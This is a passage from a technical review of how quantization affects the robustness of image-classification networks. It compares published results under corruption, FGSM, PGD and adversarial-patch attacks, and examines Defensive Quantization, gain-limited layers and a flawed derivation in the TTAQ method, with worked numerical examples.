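The experiment can't establish how strong the effect is. Pang and colleagues chart the variances but don't discuss their size or divide them by the variance of the clean logits. LSQ also continues training from the finished full-precision network, and longer training often makes a classifier's logits larger, which would raise the variance even without rounding.

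### Attacks that target the network directly

The best-known evidence that low-bit networks are easier to attack is the 2019 experiment by Lin and colleagues. They attacked a Wide ResNet on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using FGSM at strength 8 and rounding the activations to between one and five bits. The last column subtracts the accuracy gap on clean images from the gap under attack:

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Extra loss (points) |
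|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | – |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 9.0 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 19.4 |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 23.2 |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 20.9 |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | −22.5 |

At five bits, the network is almost as accurate as the original on clean images but clearly less accurate under attack. In VGG-16, the five-bit gap under attack is even larger, at 25.3 points. The bottom two rows are less informative. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so these networks have no useful accuracy left to lose, and the one-bit network already misclassifies most clean images.

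Gradient masking in the low-bit networks can't explain this result, because it would make them look more robust. But FGSM is a weak test because it takes only a single step. The ordinary full-precision network isn't robust, even though it keeps 39.3% of its accuracy at strength 8. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a stronger attack left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with about 4% at a quarter of that strength. Lin and colleagues warn that a single step can go in a false direction if the loss curves sharply. A stronger attack would probably bring accuracy close to zero in every row, and the gap would vanish. The table does show that a crude single-step attack does more harm to these low-bit networks than to the full-precision one.

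*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) reports the opposite, that quantization makes networks more resilient. The experiments used DoReFa-Net, a form of QAT, to train networks from scratch with low-bit weights and activations in all but the first and last layers. Each attack started from images that the network in question classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy don't affect the results. These are the accuracies under FGSM and under a universal perturbation (one pattern for all images), along with the average distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to cause an error:

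| Bits | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, universal | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 33.7% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 0.111 |
| 16 | 48.0% | 36.7% | 17.5% | 0.112 |
| 12 | 49.3% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0.102 |
| 8 | 67.8% | 29.9% | 19.2% | 0.155 |
| 4 | 71.5% | 29.2% | 16.9% | 0.249 |
| 2 | 75.0% | 20.6% | 15.4% | 0.360 |
| 1 | 84.5% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 0.822 |

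On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 bits, or 65,536 levels, is far too fine to triple a network's accuracy under FGSM. The cause must be something else that DoReFa-Net changes, such as clipping every activation to between 0 and 1, which also blocks the gradient wherever an activation is outside that range. The 16-bit network is therefore a better baseline than the full-precision one. From 16 bits down to one, accuracy under FGSM falls from 36.7% to 13.7%, so the study's results are consistent with those of Lin and colleagues on the effect of removing bits.

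On MNIST, accuracy under FGSM rises as bits are removed, even with the 16-bit network as the baseline. Rounding may filter out some of the perturbation, since it works well on digits against a plain background. But the study attributes the better results against FGSM and the universal perturbation to gradient masking, so they can't count as evidence of robustness. The gain against the universal perturbation is also inconsistent, since the networks with one, two and four bits did worse than full precision on CIFAR-10.

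The Carlini–Wagner results are stronger evidence that low-bit networks are less sensitive. This attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.1% or less at every bit width, but the input changes it found were 7.4 times as large at one bit as at full precision. At 12 and 16 bits they were about the same size as at full precision, so the effect seems to come from coarse rounding. But smaller changes than the ones the attack found might also have worked. The attack took 25 gradient steps per attempt, and the study notes that it had trouble converging at low bit widths, so misleading gradients could explain the larger changes.

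A gradient-free attack could settle the matter if it ran for long enough. The study's Boundary Attack starts from a random image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original, using only the network's predictions. On CIFAR-10 it ran for only 12 iterations and stopped at distances between 2.4 and 3.1, more than 20 times what the Carlini–Wagner attack needed at full precision, so it was far from finding the smallest harmful change. On MNIST, the distances were smaller for the networks with two to 16 bits than for the full-precision network, and larger only for the one-bit network. In a longer run of 1,000 iterations, the images for the one-bit network stayed heavily distorted, while those for the full-precision network were much cleaner after 200. This is the study's best evidence of real robustness, but it applies only to one-bit networks that classify digits.

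### Attacks made at another precision

An attacker may have the public full-precision network but not the low-bit version on a device. Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer very poorly between the two, and also between low-bit networks with different bit widths. They suggest this happens because clean and perturbed values can round to the same level and because the networks' gradients point in different directions. They propose using this poor transfer as a defence by combining networks of several precisions.

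*TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.05 between the input gradients of a full-precision network and its 2-bit counterpart, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A very small step along the full-precision gradient would therefore raise the 2-bit network's loss only 5% as much as an equal step along the 2-bit network's own gradient. The similarity was also 0.05 for a 5-bit network, so the number of bits can't be the main reason the gradients differ, but retraining may be. Attacks on the brain-signal network EEGNet transferred almost perfectly between its full-precision and 8-bit versions.

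Adversarial patches are a different kind of attack. A patch is a small, visible square that the attacker adds to an image, with no limit on how much its pixels change. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on full-precision networks and tried them on low-bit networks trained by QAT. On CIFAR-10 the patches measured 6 by 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, for two ways of making patches:

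| Network and patch type | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86.43% | 83.24% | 76.22% | 73.08% |
| ResNet-56, GAP | 84.40% | 56.69% | 54.22% | 47.91% |
| VGG-19, LAVAN | 88.95% | 85.56% | 79.81% | 77.19% |
| VGG-19, GAP | 95.79% | 59.65% | 48.70% | 40.69% |

Guesmi and colleagues stress that patches still work at 2 bits, and LAVAN patches clearly do, even when the architecture changes too. A LAVAN patch made on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a 2-bit VGG-19 in 70.21% of cases, compared with 78.82% at full precision. GAP patches, however, were only about half as successful at 2 bits. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* also reports that low precision weakens attacks spread over all the pixels but gives little protection against patches.

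The size of the changes is a likely reason. A patch can change its pixels by their full range, and rounding has little effect on shifts of several quantization steps.

Most of the fall in the GAP rows happens between 32 and 8 bits, where rounding errors are still small. Retraining the weights could explain this for the networks in the table, but 8-bit PTQ, which involves no full retraining, had a similar effect. It reduced LAVAN's success rate against Swin-S, a vision transformer, from 91.80% to 62.11%. Guesmi and colleagues don't explain why such a small loss of precision has such a large effect.

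The attacker optimised these patches for the full-precision network, so the lower success rates also don't show that low-bit networks are less sensitive to patches. A fair comparison would optimise a new patch for each bit width and test it at that width. Patches seem to transfer well in the other direction. Those made at 2 bits fooled an undefended full-precision network in 91.18% of cases, compared with 92.33% for the standard patches of the same size.

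### Why the studies disagree

Sorting the experiments by method explains much of the conflict:

| Study | Low-bit parts | Method | Test | Does the test follow the low-bit network's gradients? | Low-bit network compared with full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | Weights and activations, 3 bits | PTQ | Corruption | No | Much worse |
| Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues | Weights, 4 bits | PTQ | Corruption, new styles | No | Worse |
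| Xiao and colleagues | Weights, 2 or 4 bits; activations, 4 bits | PTQ | Corruption, with adaptation | No | Worse |
| Pang and colleagues | Weights and activations | QAT | Random noise | No | Output varies more |
| Lin and colleagues | Activations, 1 to 5 bits | QAT | FGSM | Yes | Worse |
| *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* | Weights and activations, 1 to 16 bits | QAT | Five direct attacks | Yes, except the Boundary Attack | Usually better |
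| Guesmi and colleagues | Weights and activations, 2 to 8 bits | QAT and PTQ | Patches from full precision | No | Patches succeed less often |

The answer depends most on the kind of test. In all four studies that used corruption or random noise, the low-bit network did worse than the full-precision one. Gradient masking can't distort these results because the tests don't use gradients. The results that favour low-bit networks come from attacks that follow the low-bit network's gradients or were optimised for another network, and both kinds of attack may be poorly matched to the low-bit network.

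The 16-bit networks show that a quantization method can change the result of an attack even when it removes almost no precision. Anyone who compares a 4-bit network only with a full-precision baseline would wrongly attribute the whole difference between them to the lower precision.

Whether weights or activations are rounded matters mainly for attacks, because rounding activations can make an attacker's gradients misleading, while rounding weights usually doesn't. The DeiT-S results show that 4-bit weights alone can do harm under corruption. Low-bit networks can also do better than full-precision ones against weak attacks but worse against strong ones.

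The role of PTQ and QAT is harder to judge, because all three corruption studies in the table use PTQ and most of the attack studies use QAT. The choice of method could therefore explain some of the apparent difference between corruption and attack results. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* ran both kinds of test and also found that lower-bit models did better against attacks and worse against corruption. The one direct comparison of PTQ and QAT here shows a small difference. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels succeeded against 88.17% of images at full precision, 85.24% after 8-bit PTQ and 81.56% after 8-bit QAT.

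## Can limiting each layer's gain keep perturbations small?

Limiting gain helps against weak attacks, but on its own it gives little protection against strong ones. In the best-known test, a penalty on the weights raised a classifier's accuracy under a single-step attack from 39.3% to 49.1%, and rounding the activations raised it by up to another 2.7 points. A multi-step attack of the same strength cut accuracy to 4%, even with a stronger penalty. The penalty helped more when combined with adversarial training.

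### How Defensive Quantization works

Lin and colleagues developed Defensive Quantization after finding that 3-bit rounding reduced weak perturbations and enlarged strong ones. They argue that if no layer enlarges a perturbation, it stays small enough for rounding to remove. A network's gain is at most the product of its layers' gains, so keeping every layer's gain at or below 1 is enough to prevent the network from enlarging a perturbation.

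The gain of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix W. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. Computing them at every training step would take too long, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss instead:

loss = classification loss + (β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over the layers, Wᵀ is the transpose of W, I is the identity matrix, ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW = I, every singular value of W is 1, so the layer preserves all lengths. The penalty comes from Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017.

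A convolution has a four-dimensional block of weights, so Lin and colleagues reshape it into a matrix with one row per output channel. A 3×3 convolution from 160 channels to 160 becomes a matrix with 160 rows and 160 × 9 = 1,440 columns. Luo and colleagues point out that WᵀW = I requires at least as many rows as columns, so the penalty on this layer can never reach zero. This turns out to be harmless. For a matrix with more columns than rows, writing the penalty in terms of the singular values σ gives

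‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σ (σ² − 1)² + (columns − rows)

The last term is a constant, 1,280 in this case, so training still moves the singular values towards 1.

Residual blocks need a separate change, because h + F(h) can double a perturbation even if F has a gain of 1. Lin and colleagues replace the sum with a convex combination, a·h + (1 − a)·F(h), where the network learns a value of a between 0 and 1. If F has a gain of at most 1, so does the whole block. Their Wide ResNet has 12 residual blocks, so this change lowers the worst-case growth across them from a factor of 2¹² = 4,096 to 1.

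### A two-by-two example

Take the matrix

W = [0.9, 1.2; −0.4, 0.3]

with the semicolon separating its rows. It turns the input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, into (1.5, 0). It turns the perpendicular input (−0.8, 0.6) into (0, 0.5). The singular values are therefore 1.5 and 0.5, and the gain is 1.5. Multiplying out gives WᵀW = [0.97, 0.96; 0.96, 1.53], and the squared entries of WᵀW − I add up to 2.125. The formula with singular values gives the same result: (2.25 − 1)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 2.125.

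With learning rate r, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes W to W − 2rβW(WᵀW − I). Each singular value σ becomes σ − 2rβσ(σ² − 1), and the singular vectors stay the same.

| 2rβ | 1.5 becomes | 0.5 becomes | ‖WᵀW − I‖² afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1.4996 | 0.5001 | 2.122 |
| 0.2 | 1.125 | 0.575 | 0.519 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.688 | 0.745 |

The first row uses realistic settings, with the initial learning rate of 0.1 and β = 0.001. With these settings, the penalty would take about 2,900 steps to bring the larger singular value down to 1.1, although momentum in the optimiser speeds this up. Meanwhile, the classification loss moves the weights in other directions. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited gain, concludes that such a penalty brings the weights close to orthogonality but enforces no strict limit.

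The last row shows one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm, a 1971 method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The larger singular value overshoots here. Brau and colleagues avoid this by first rescaling the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1.

The smaller singular value rises in every row, so the penalty also makes the layer shrink perturbations less in the directions where it used to shrink them. A perfectly orthogonal layer preserves the length of every perturbation.

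### What the penalty leaves out

The gain of a 3×3 convolution can be up to √9 = 3 times the norm of its reshaped matrix, because each input pixel appears in at most nine patches. For example, a kernel with one input channel, one output channel and all nine weights equal to 1/3 reshapes to a single row of length 1, which is the ideal value. But on a uniform image each output pixel is 9 × 1/3 = 3 times the input, so the gain is 3. A kernel with 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere gets the same penalty and has a gain of 1. Over ten layers, the gap between norm and gain can compound to a factor of up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

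Batch normalization weakens the link further. It follows each convolution and divides each channel by its typical variation. If all the convolution's weights double, the variation doubles too, and the normalized output stays the same. Shrinking all of a layer's singular values from 2 to 1 would therefore leave the network's function unchanged. The penalty can still even out the singular values within a layer, but the overall scale depends on the normalization, which the penalty doesn't cover. Lin and colleagues report their trained networks' accuracies but not their gains, so we don't know whether those networks are non-expansive.

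The penalty doesn't cover rounding either. Rounding has no finite gain, and the limit on the size of its jumps is too loose to be useful in a large layer. At four bits and a range from 0 to 6, the rounding step Δ is 0.4. A layer of the Wide ResNet with 160 channels of 32 × 32 values has 163,840 activations, so rounding could add up to Δ√163,840 = 162 to the distance between two inputs. By comparison, an attack of strength 8 on a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 1.74.

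The penalty may still work in practice, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that it will, so its effect has to be measured in experiments.

### Results under a single-step attack

Lin and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with three penalty strengths, rounded the activations and left the weights at full precision. These are the accuracies under FGSM at strength 8:

| β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
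|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

At β = 0.001, the penalty closes the gap between low-bit and full-precision networks. Most of the improvement comes from the penalty itself, which raises the full-precision network's accuracy by 9.8 points. Rounding adds another 0.7 to 2.7 points. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a point, and accuracy also varies between training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

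Lin and colleagues write that the low-bit networks are consistently more robust than the full-precision one, but this holds only at β = 0.001. With the weakest penalty, four of the five low-bit networks did worse than full precision. Lin and colleagues also write that fewer bits help because coarse rounding removes larger perturbations. This fits the top row, but at β = 0.001 the five-bit network did best. In a separate test at four bits, accuracy under attack peaked at β = 0.002 and fell slowly at higher values.

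The effect on clean images is much larger. With one-bit activations, clean accuracy rose from 42.0% to 95.8%, nearly the same as at full precision. Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to a narrower range of activations, which reduces clipping. They support this with two 4-bit networks that differ only in whether ReLU clips at 1 or at 6. The two networks are mathematically equivalent after rescaling, but they reached 93.49% and 94.41% without the penalty, and 95.14% and 95.09% with it. A rise of more than 50 points at one bit is still surprising and deserves independent replication. If the ordinary networks kept their usual residual sums, the change to the residual blocks may also explain part of the rise.

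### Results under stronger attacks

For their other tests, Lin and colleagues used one-bit activations and β = 0.002, the settings they considered most robust. They compared the result with ordinary training and with two kinds of adversarial training. R+FGSM training uses single-step attacks that begin with a random step, while PGD training uses multi-step attacks. The transferred attacks come from a separate VGG-16 network. All figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

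| Training | Clean | FGSM, strength 8 | PGD, 8 | PGD, 16 | Transferred PGD, 8 | Transferred PGD, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Ordinary + Defensive Quantization | 95.9 | 53 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 27 |
| R+FGSM | 91.6 | 52 | 43 | 11 | 91 | 89 |
| R+FGSM + Defensive Quantization | 94.0 | 63 | 50 | 22 | 92 | 92 |
| PGD | 86.6 | 46 | 44 | 20 | 83 | 83 |
| PGD + Defensive Quantization | 87.5 | 53 | 50 | 22 | 86 | 86 |

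Without adversarial training, the method gains 14 points under FGSM but only 3 under PGD, and nothing at strength 16. The PGD attack used ten steps at strength 8, which isn't especially strong.

Lin and colleagues' claim that the method "consistently improves the black-box robustness" is true of their tests on SVHN, where accuracy never fell and rose by up to 12 points, but not of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell in five of the six black-box tests. The largest drops, from 64% to 50% and from 42% to 27%, were both under transferred PGD.

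The second row also gives a reason to distrust the FGSM results. At strength 16, the penalised one-bit network's accuracy was 42% under white-box FGSM but 27% on images made on a different network. White-box attacks usually do more damage than transferred images, as they did to the ordinary network, whose accuracy was 29% under white-box FGSM and 42% on transferred images. Gradient masking therefore seems to weaken FGSM somewhat on the penalised network, and part of that network's gain under FGSM is probably not robustness. The masking can't be severe, because white-box PGD still finds the harmful perturbations.

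The method looks better when combined with adversarial training. Added to R+FGSM training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 43% to 50% at strength 8 and from 11% to 22% at strength 16. It also raised clean accuracy. On SVHN, the same combination raised accuracy at strength 8 from 30% to 47%. These comparisons don't include a full-precision network with the penalty, so they can't show whether the rounding contributed to the improvement.

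### Choosing each layer's precision

Other researchers apply the same measure to the error in the weights. If quantization changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW and an attack changes its input from x to x + Δx, the output changes by

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

WΔx is the inherited change and ΔWx is the quantization error on the clean input. The last term, ΔWΔx, is exactly the interaction term for a single linear layer with rounded weights. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, leave it out of their analysis because they expect it to be small. But the gain of ΔW limits both terms that come from rounding, ΔWx and ΔWΔx, so limiting that gain also limits the interaction.

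Song and colleagues' algorithm starts each layer at one bit and adds bits until the gain of the rounded weights is no more than 110% of the original gain and the gain of ΔW is below 0.3 (or below 1.5 in layers whose original gain is 3 or more). It tries both evenly and logarithmically spaced levels and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. They chose the thresholds by experiment. Under the 1.5 limit, the worst-case interaction in a layer with a gain of 3 could still be half as large as the worst-case inherited change.

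They tested the algorithm on an adversarially trained 32-layer Wide ResNet, rounding only the weights. Both this paper and its 2020 predecessor, *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, found that adversarially trained networks lost accuracy faster than others as their weights were rounded to fewer bits.

| Weights | Clean | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3% | 46.8% |
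| 3 bits, evenly spaced | 19.8% | 17.7% |
| 3 bits, logarithmic | 33.9% | 28.5% |
| Chosen for each layer | 81.8% | 48.6% |

The algorithm gave nine layers two bits, three layers four bits and the other twenty layers three bits. That averages 2.8 bits per layer, so the improvement didn't require more precision overall. Most of the improvement came from recovering clean accuracy, though, because the uniform 3-bit networks had already failed without any attack.

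The results only weakly support using the gain of ΔW as the criterion. On CIFAR-10, the gain averaged 0.26 with both the logarithmic and the layer-by-layer settings across the layers where they differ, yet clean accuracy differed by 48 points. The gain's standard deviation fell from 0.39 to 0.13, so a few badly rounded layers may have caused most of the damage. On MNIST, the average gain halved from 1.83 to 0.91, but clean accuracy rose only from 93.5% to 94.3%. The criterion also doesn't account for how later layers change the error, whereas the bound that Yahyati and colleagues use multiplies each layer's error by the gains of all later layers.

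The three layers that received four bits were the first, the second and the last. Designers often give the first and last layers extra precision anyway, and that simpler rule might have worked just as well. Song and colleagues don't compare their choice with it.

### Architectures that keep errors from growing

A third approach builds the limit into the shape of the network. A residual network resembles a numerical solution of a differential equation, with each block as one step in time. Numerical analysts have long known how to choose steps so that rounding errors don't grow. Ben-Yair, Ben Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks Through the Lens of Partial Differential Equations*, apply this to low-bit networks with the symmetric block

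x_next = x − h·Kᵀσ(Kx)

where K is a convolution, σ is here the activation function and h is the step size. The block uses the same weights twice, once as K and once transposed. An error η in the input then becomes

η_next = (I − h·KᵀΩK)η + new rounding errors

where Ω is a diagonal matrix. With ReLU its entries lie between 0 and 1. The matrix KᵀΩK can never have negative eigenvalues, so subtracting a small enough multiple of it can't enlarge an error. For ReLU, the condition is h < 2/‖K‖², where ‖K‖ is the gain of K. An ordinary residual block has two unrelated convolutions in place of Kᵀ and K, and no step size guarantees the same for it.

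Suppose K is the single number 2, so h must be below 0.5. With h = 0.4 and the ReLU active, each block multiplies the error by 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6, and 0.6% of it is left after ten blocks. With h = 0.6, the factor is −1.4, and the error grows 29-fold over ten blocks. If the ReLU is inactive, the factor is exactly 1 for any h. Old errors persist while each block adds a new one, so the total can grow in proportion to depth. Ben-Yair and colleagues describe the error as decaying, but it does not decay in directions where the ReLU is inactive.

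They trained ordinary and symmetric networks at W4A4. They then ran each network twice on the same images, with 4-bit and with 32-bit activations, and measured the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, W4A4 | Difference in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 92.6% | 0.076 |
| Symmetric version | 92.1% | 91.6% | 0.024 |
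| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 69.6% | 0.14 |
| Symmetric version | 68.4% | 66.1% | 0.031 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 74.7% | 0.019 |
| Symmetric version | 76.8% | 75.0% | 0.0083 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 69.8% | 0.083 |
| Symmetric version | 73.1% | 70.9% | 0.058 |

The difference was 1.4 to 4.5 times smaller in the symmetric networks than in the ordinary ones, where it grew from layer to layer. The symmetric networks lost 1.1 to 3.6 points of accuracy at full precision, but the ResNets among them also had about half as many weights as the originals. At W4A4, two of the four symmetric networks were more accurate than the originals.

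A smaller difference in activations isn't necessarily useful. The ordinary ResNet-56 classified 92.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with rounded activations and 92.9% without, so its larger internal differences did little harm. The measure also isn't relative to the size of the activations, so a network with smaller activations would score better. It measures quantization error, since it compares one input at two precisions. The same algebra applies to two different inputs, but Ben-Yair and colleagues didn't perturb any images.

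They also smoothed the activations inside the network, using a step borrowed from image denoising that removes extreme values. In one example, three rounds of smoothing cut the mean squared 4-bit rounding error from 0.16 to 0.05. With this step, ResNet-20 reached 70.32% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at three bits, compared with 70.35% at full precision.

### Exact limits, and what rounding does to them

Since 2019, researchers have moved from penalties to layers whose gain can't exceed 1. Brau and colleagues describe two main ways to build them. The first computes each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that keeps the matrix's gain at or below 1. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its gain, which would turn the singular values 1.5 and 0.5 of the earlier example into 1 and 0.33. The second starts with orthogonal matrices and uses an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal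 at every step. For convolutions, an exact method can split the operation into spatial frequencies and limit the gain at each one. The kernel of nine weights of 1/3 would exceed the limit at frequency zero, where its gain is 3.

Limiting a network's gain gives a robustness guarantee that takes only one forward pass to compute. If the gain is at most L and the top class leads by M, no perturbation shorter than M/(L√2) can change the prediction. An attack of strength 8 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of up to 1.74, so at L = 1 the network would need a lead of 2.46 to guarantee that it withstands every such attack. These networks therefore also need a training loss that rewards large leads. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 is enough to erase it. A network with limited gain has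 a guaranteed radius of 0.24, which is larger but still only about a seventh of 1.74.

The guarantee has several costs:

- Some exact convolutions need a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training, and others have to recompute part of the layer for every input.
- Larger guaranteed radii usually lower clean accuracy. More data helps, but on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training set adds only about 5% to the share of images with a correct and guaranteed prediction.
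- Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Tighter limits on the whole network take even more computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) says that accurate methods rely on large optimisation problems that scale poorly. It replaces one large constraint with layer-by-layer constraints on random low-dimensional projections, and reports competitive accuracy with better bounds on datasets up to ImageNet.

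Rounding weights to low precision can break an exact limit on a layer's gain. The rotation matrix [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6] has a gain of exactly 1. Rounding its entries to multiples of 0.5 gives [0.5, 1; −1, 0.5], which has a gain of 1.118. Twenty such layers in a row could enlarge a perturbation by a factor of 9.3. A designer would therefore have to check or restore the limit after rounding, which is the purpose of Song and colleagues' 110% rule. Defensive Quantization doesn't test this case because it leaves the weights unrounded. Errors can arise even in ordinary computer arithmetic. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although attacks within the certified distance often succeeded.

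*Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) aims to preserve the original network's gradients in low-bit language models instead of limiting the network's gain. Post-training quantization usually aims to keep each layer's output WX close to the original. The paper adds a second aim, to keep WᵀG close to its original value, where G is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. This is a more selective version of the criterion that Song and colleagues use. A small input change Δx acts through the weight error ΔW to change the loss by about GᵀΔWΔx. If ΔWᵀG is small, that effect is small in every direction of Δx, even if ΔW has a large gain.

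The practical improvement so far is modest. For LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, adding the second aim raised the average score on nine tasks from 46.03% to 46.67%, while the original model scored 62.01%. These scores come from unperturbed questions, so they don't show whether the method makes the model less sensitive to input changes.

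## Does reshaping the weight distribution reduce the damage?

Reshaping the weights can greatly reduce how much accuracy a network loses to rounding on ordinary images. Researchers have rarely tested it on perturbed images, so it is mostly unknown whether it also makes the network steadier when the input changes. The main exception is Perturbation Error Mitigation (PEM), part of the TTAQ method by Xiao and colleagues. PEM lowered a 4-bit classifier's error on corrupted images by 1.4 percentage points, but its derivation contains a mistake and doesn't explain the gain.

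### How Perturbation Error Mitigation works

TTAQ is meant for a network that a developer quantizes once and then uses in changing conditions. Xiao and colleagues calibrate the quantizers on 1,024 ordinary ImageNet images. During use, only the batch normalization parameters adapt, so the quantizers' step sizes and zero points stay fixed even if the activations drift.

PEM tries to limit the resulting error by changing the weights. Take one output of a layer, y = Σ W_j x_j, where the x_j are N drifted inputs. With rounded weights the output is ŷ = Σ Q(W_j) x_j. The goal is to minimise the ratio of noise to signal,

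E[(ŷ − y)²] / E[y²]

(Xiao and colleagues call this the signal-to-noise ratio, but the noise is on top.) They treat the denominator as a constant and split the numerator into a squared mean and a variance:

E[(ŷ − y)²] = (E[ŷ − y])² + Var(ŷ − y)

If the inputs are independent, with mean μ and variance σ², then y has mean Nμ·E(W) and variance Nσ²·E(W²). Here E(W) and E(W²) are averages over the channel's weights. From these two formulas Xiao and colleagues arrive at the objective

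[E(Q(W)) − E(W)]² + [E(Q(W)²) − E(W²)]

They consider this too hard to minimise directly, so they require both brackets to be zero. The rounded weights must then have the same mean and the same mean square as the original ones. To achieve this, they standardise each output channel before rounding it:

Ŵ = α(W − μ_W)/σ_W

where μ_W and σ_W are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's weights and α is a constant. They then state that rounding leaves the mean and the mean square of Ŵ unchanged.

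### Equal averages don't mean small errors

The mistake is in the variance. The objective contains the difference between two variances, Var(ŷ) − Var(y), where it should have the variance of the difference, Var(ŷ − y). With ΔW = Q(W) − W, the correct result is

E[(ŷ − y)²] = σ²·Σ(ΔW)² + μ²·(ΣΔW)²

The first term depends on how far each weight moves, and the second on whether those movements cancel. If W and Q(W) have the same mean, the second term is zero, but the first can still be large even if their mean squares also match. For example, W = (1, −1) and Q(W) = (−1, 1) both have mean 0 and mean square 1, but each weight moves by 2, so the expected squared error is 8σ², four times the expected squared output of 2σ².

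Ordinary rounding can fail in the same way as swapping the signs, which no sensible quantizer would do. Take the eight weights ±0.2, ±0.6, ±0.8 and ±1.4. Rounded to the nearest integer, they become 0 twice and ±1 three times. Rounding leaves the sum at 0 and the sum of squares at 6, so the condition holds exactly. The expected squared error is still 0.8σ², which makes the typical error 37% as large as the typical output. If the rounding errors were evenly spread, the expected squared error for eight weights would average 8/12, or 0.67σ², so meeting the condition did not reduce the error here.

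The objective measures the right thing only when the rounding errors are uncorrelated with the weights. E(Q(W)²) − E(W²) then equals the mean squared weight error, so the two mean squares can be equal only if there is no rounding error.

Standardising doesn't guarantee equal averages either. The channel (3, −1, −1, −1) has mean 0 and standard deviation √3, so with α = 1 it becomes (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), with mean square 1. A two-bit quantizer with levels −1, 0, 1 and 2 rounds this to (2, −1, −1, −1), which has mean −0.25 and mean square 1.75.

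*Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that, in linear models with perturbed inputs, quantization always increases the squared-error loss, by an amount proportional to 1/2^(2n) at n bits. This scaling follows from the corrected formula, because each extra bit halves ΔW. But unperturbed inputs give the same scaling, so the result doesn't show that a perturbation makes low precision more harmful. The claim that the loss always increases can be true only on average, because rounding a weight of 1.3 to 1 reduces the loss if its ideal value is 1.

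PEM's derivation also leaves out the problem that motivated it, because its equations round only the weights, while drift causes trouble mainly in the activation quantizers. The mean-and-spread correction by Cha and colleagues instead adjusts the activations just before they reach the quantizer. They measured how far the frequency with which the network used each quantizer level had drifted from its frequency on clean images. Their correction reduced this drift by 51.7%, while ZOA, a competing method for low-bit networks that adjusts normalization parameters, reduced it by 4.0%.

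### Putting the mean back

A standardised layer computes a different function from the original one unless something compensates for the change. The division is easy to undo, by multiplying the output by σ_W/α. The subtraction is harder, because

Σ W_j x_j = (σ_W/α)·Σ Ŵ_j x_j + μ_W·Σ x_j

and the last term depends on the input, so a fixed bias can't replace it. With W = (3, 1), the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and Ŵ = (1, −1). The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) originally give 4 and 8, but the standardised weights give 0 for both. Adding 2·Σx restores the 4 and the 8. Batch normalization can't do this, since it gives every image in a batch the same shift and scale, and here the two outputs have become identical.

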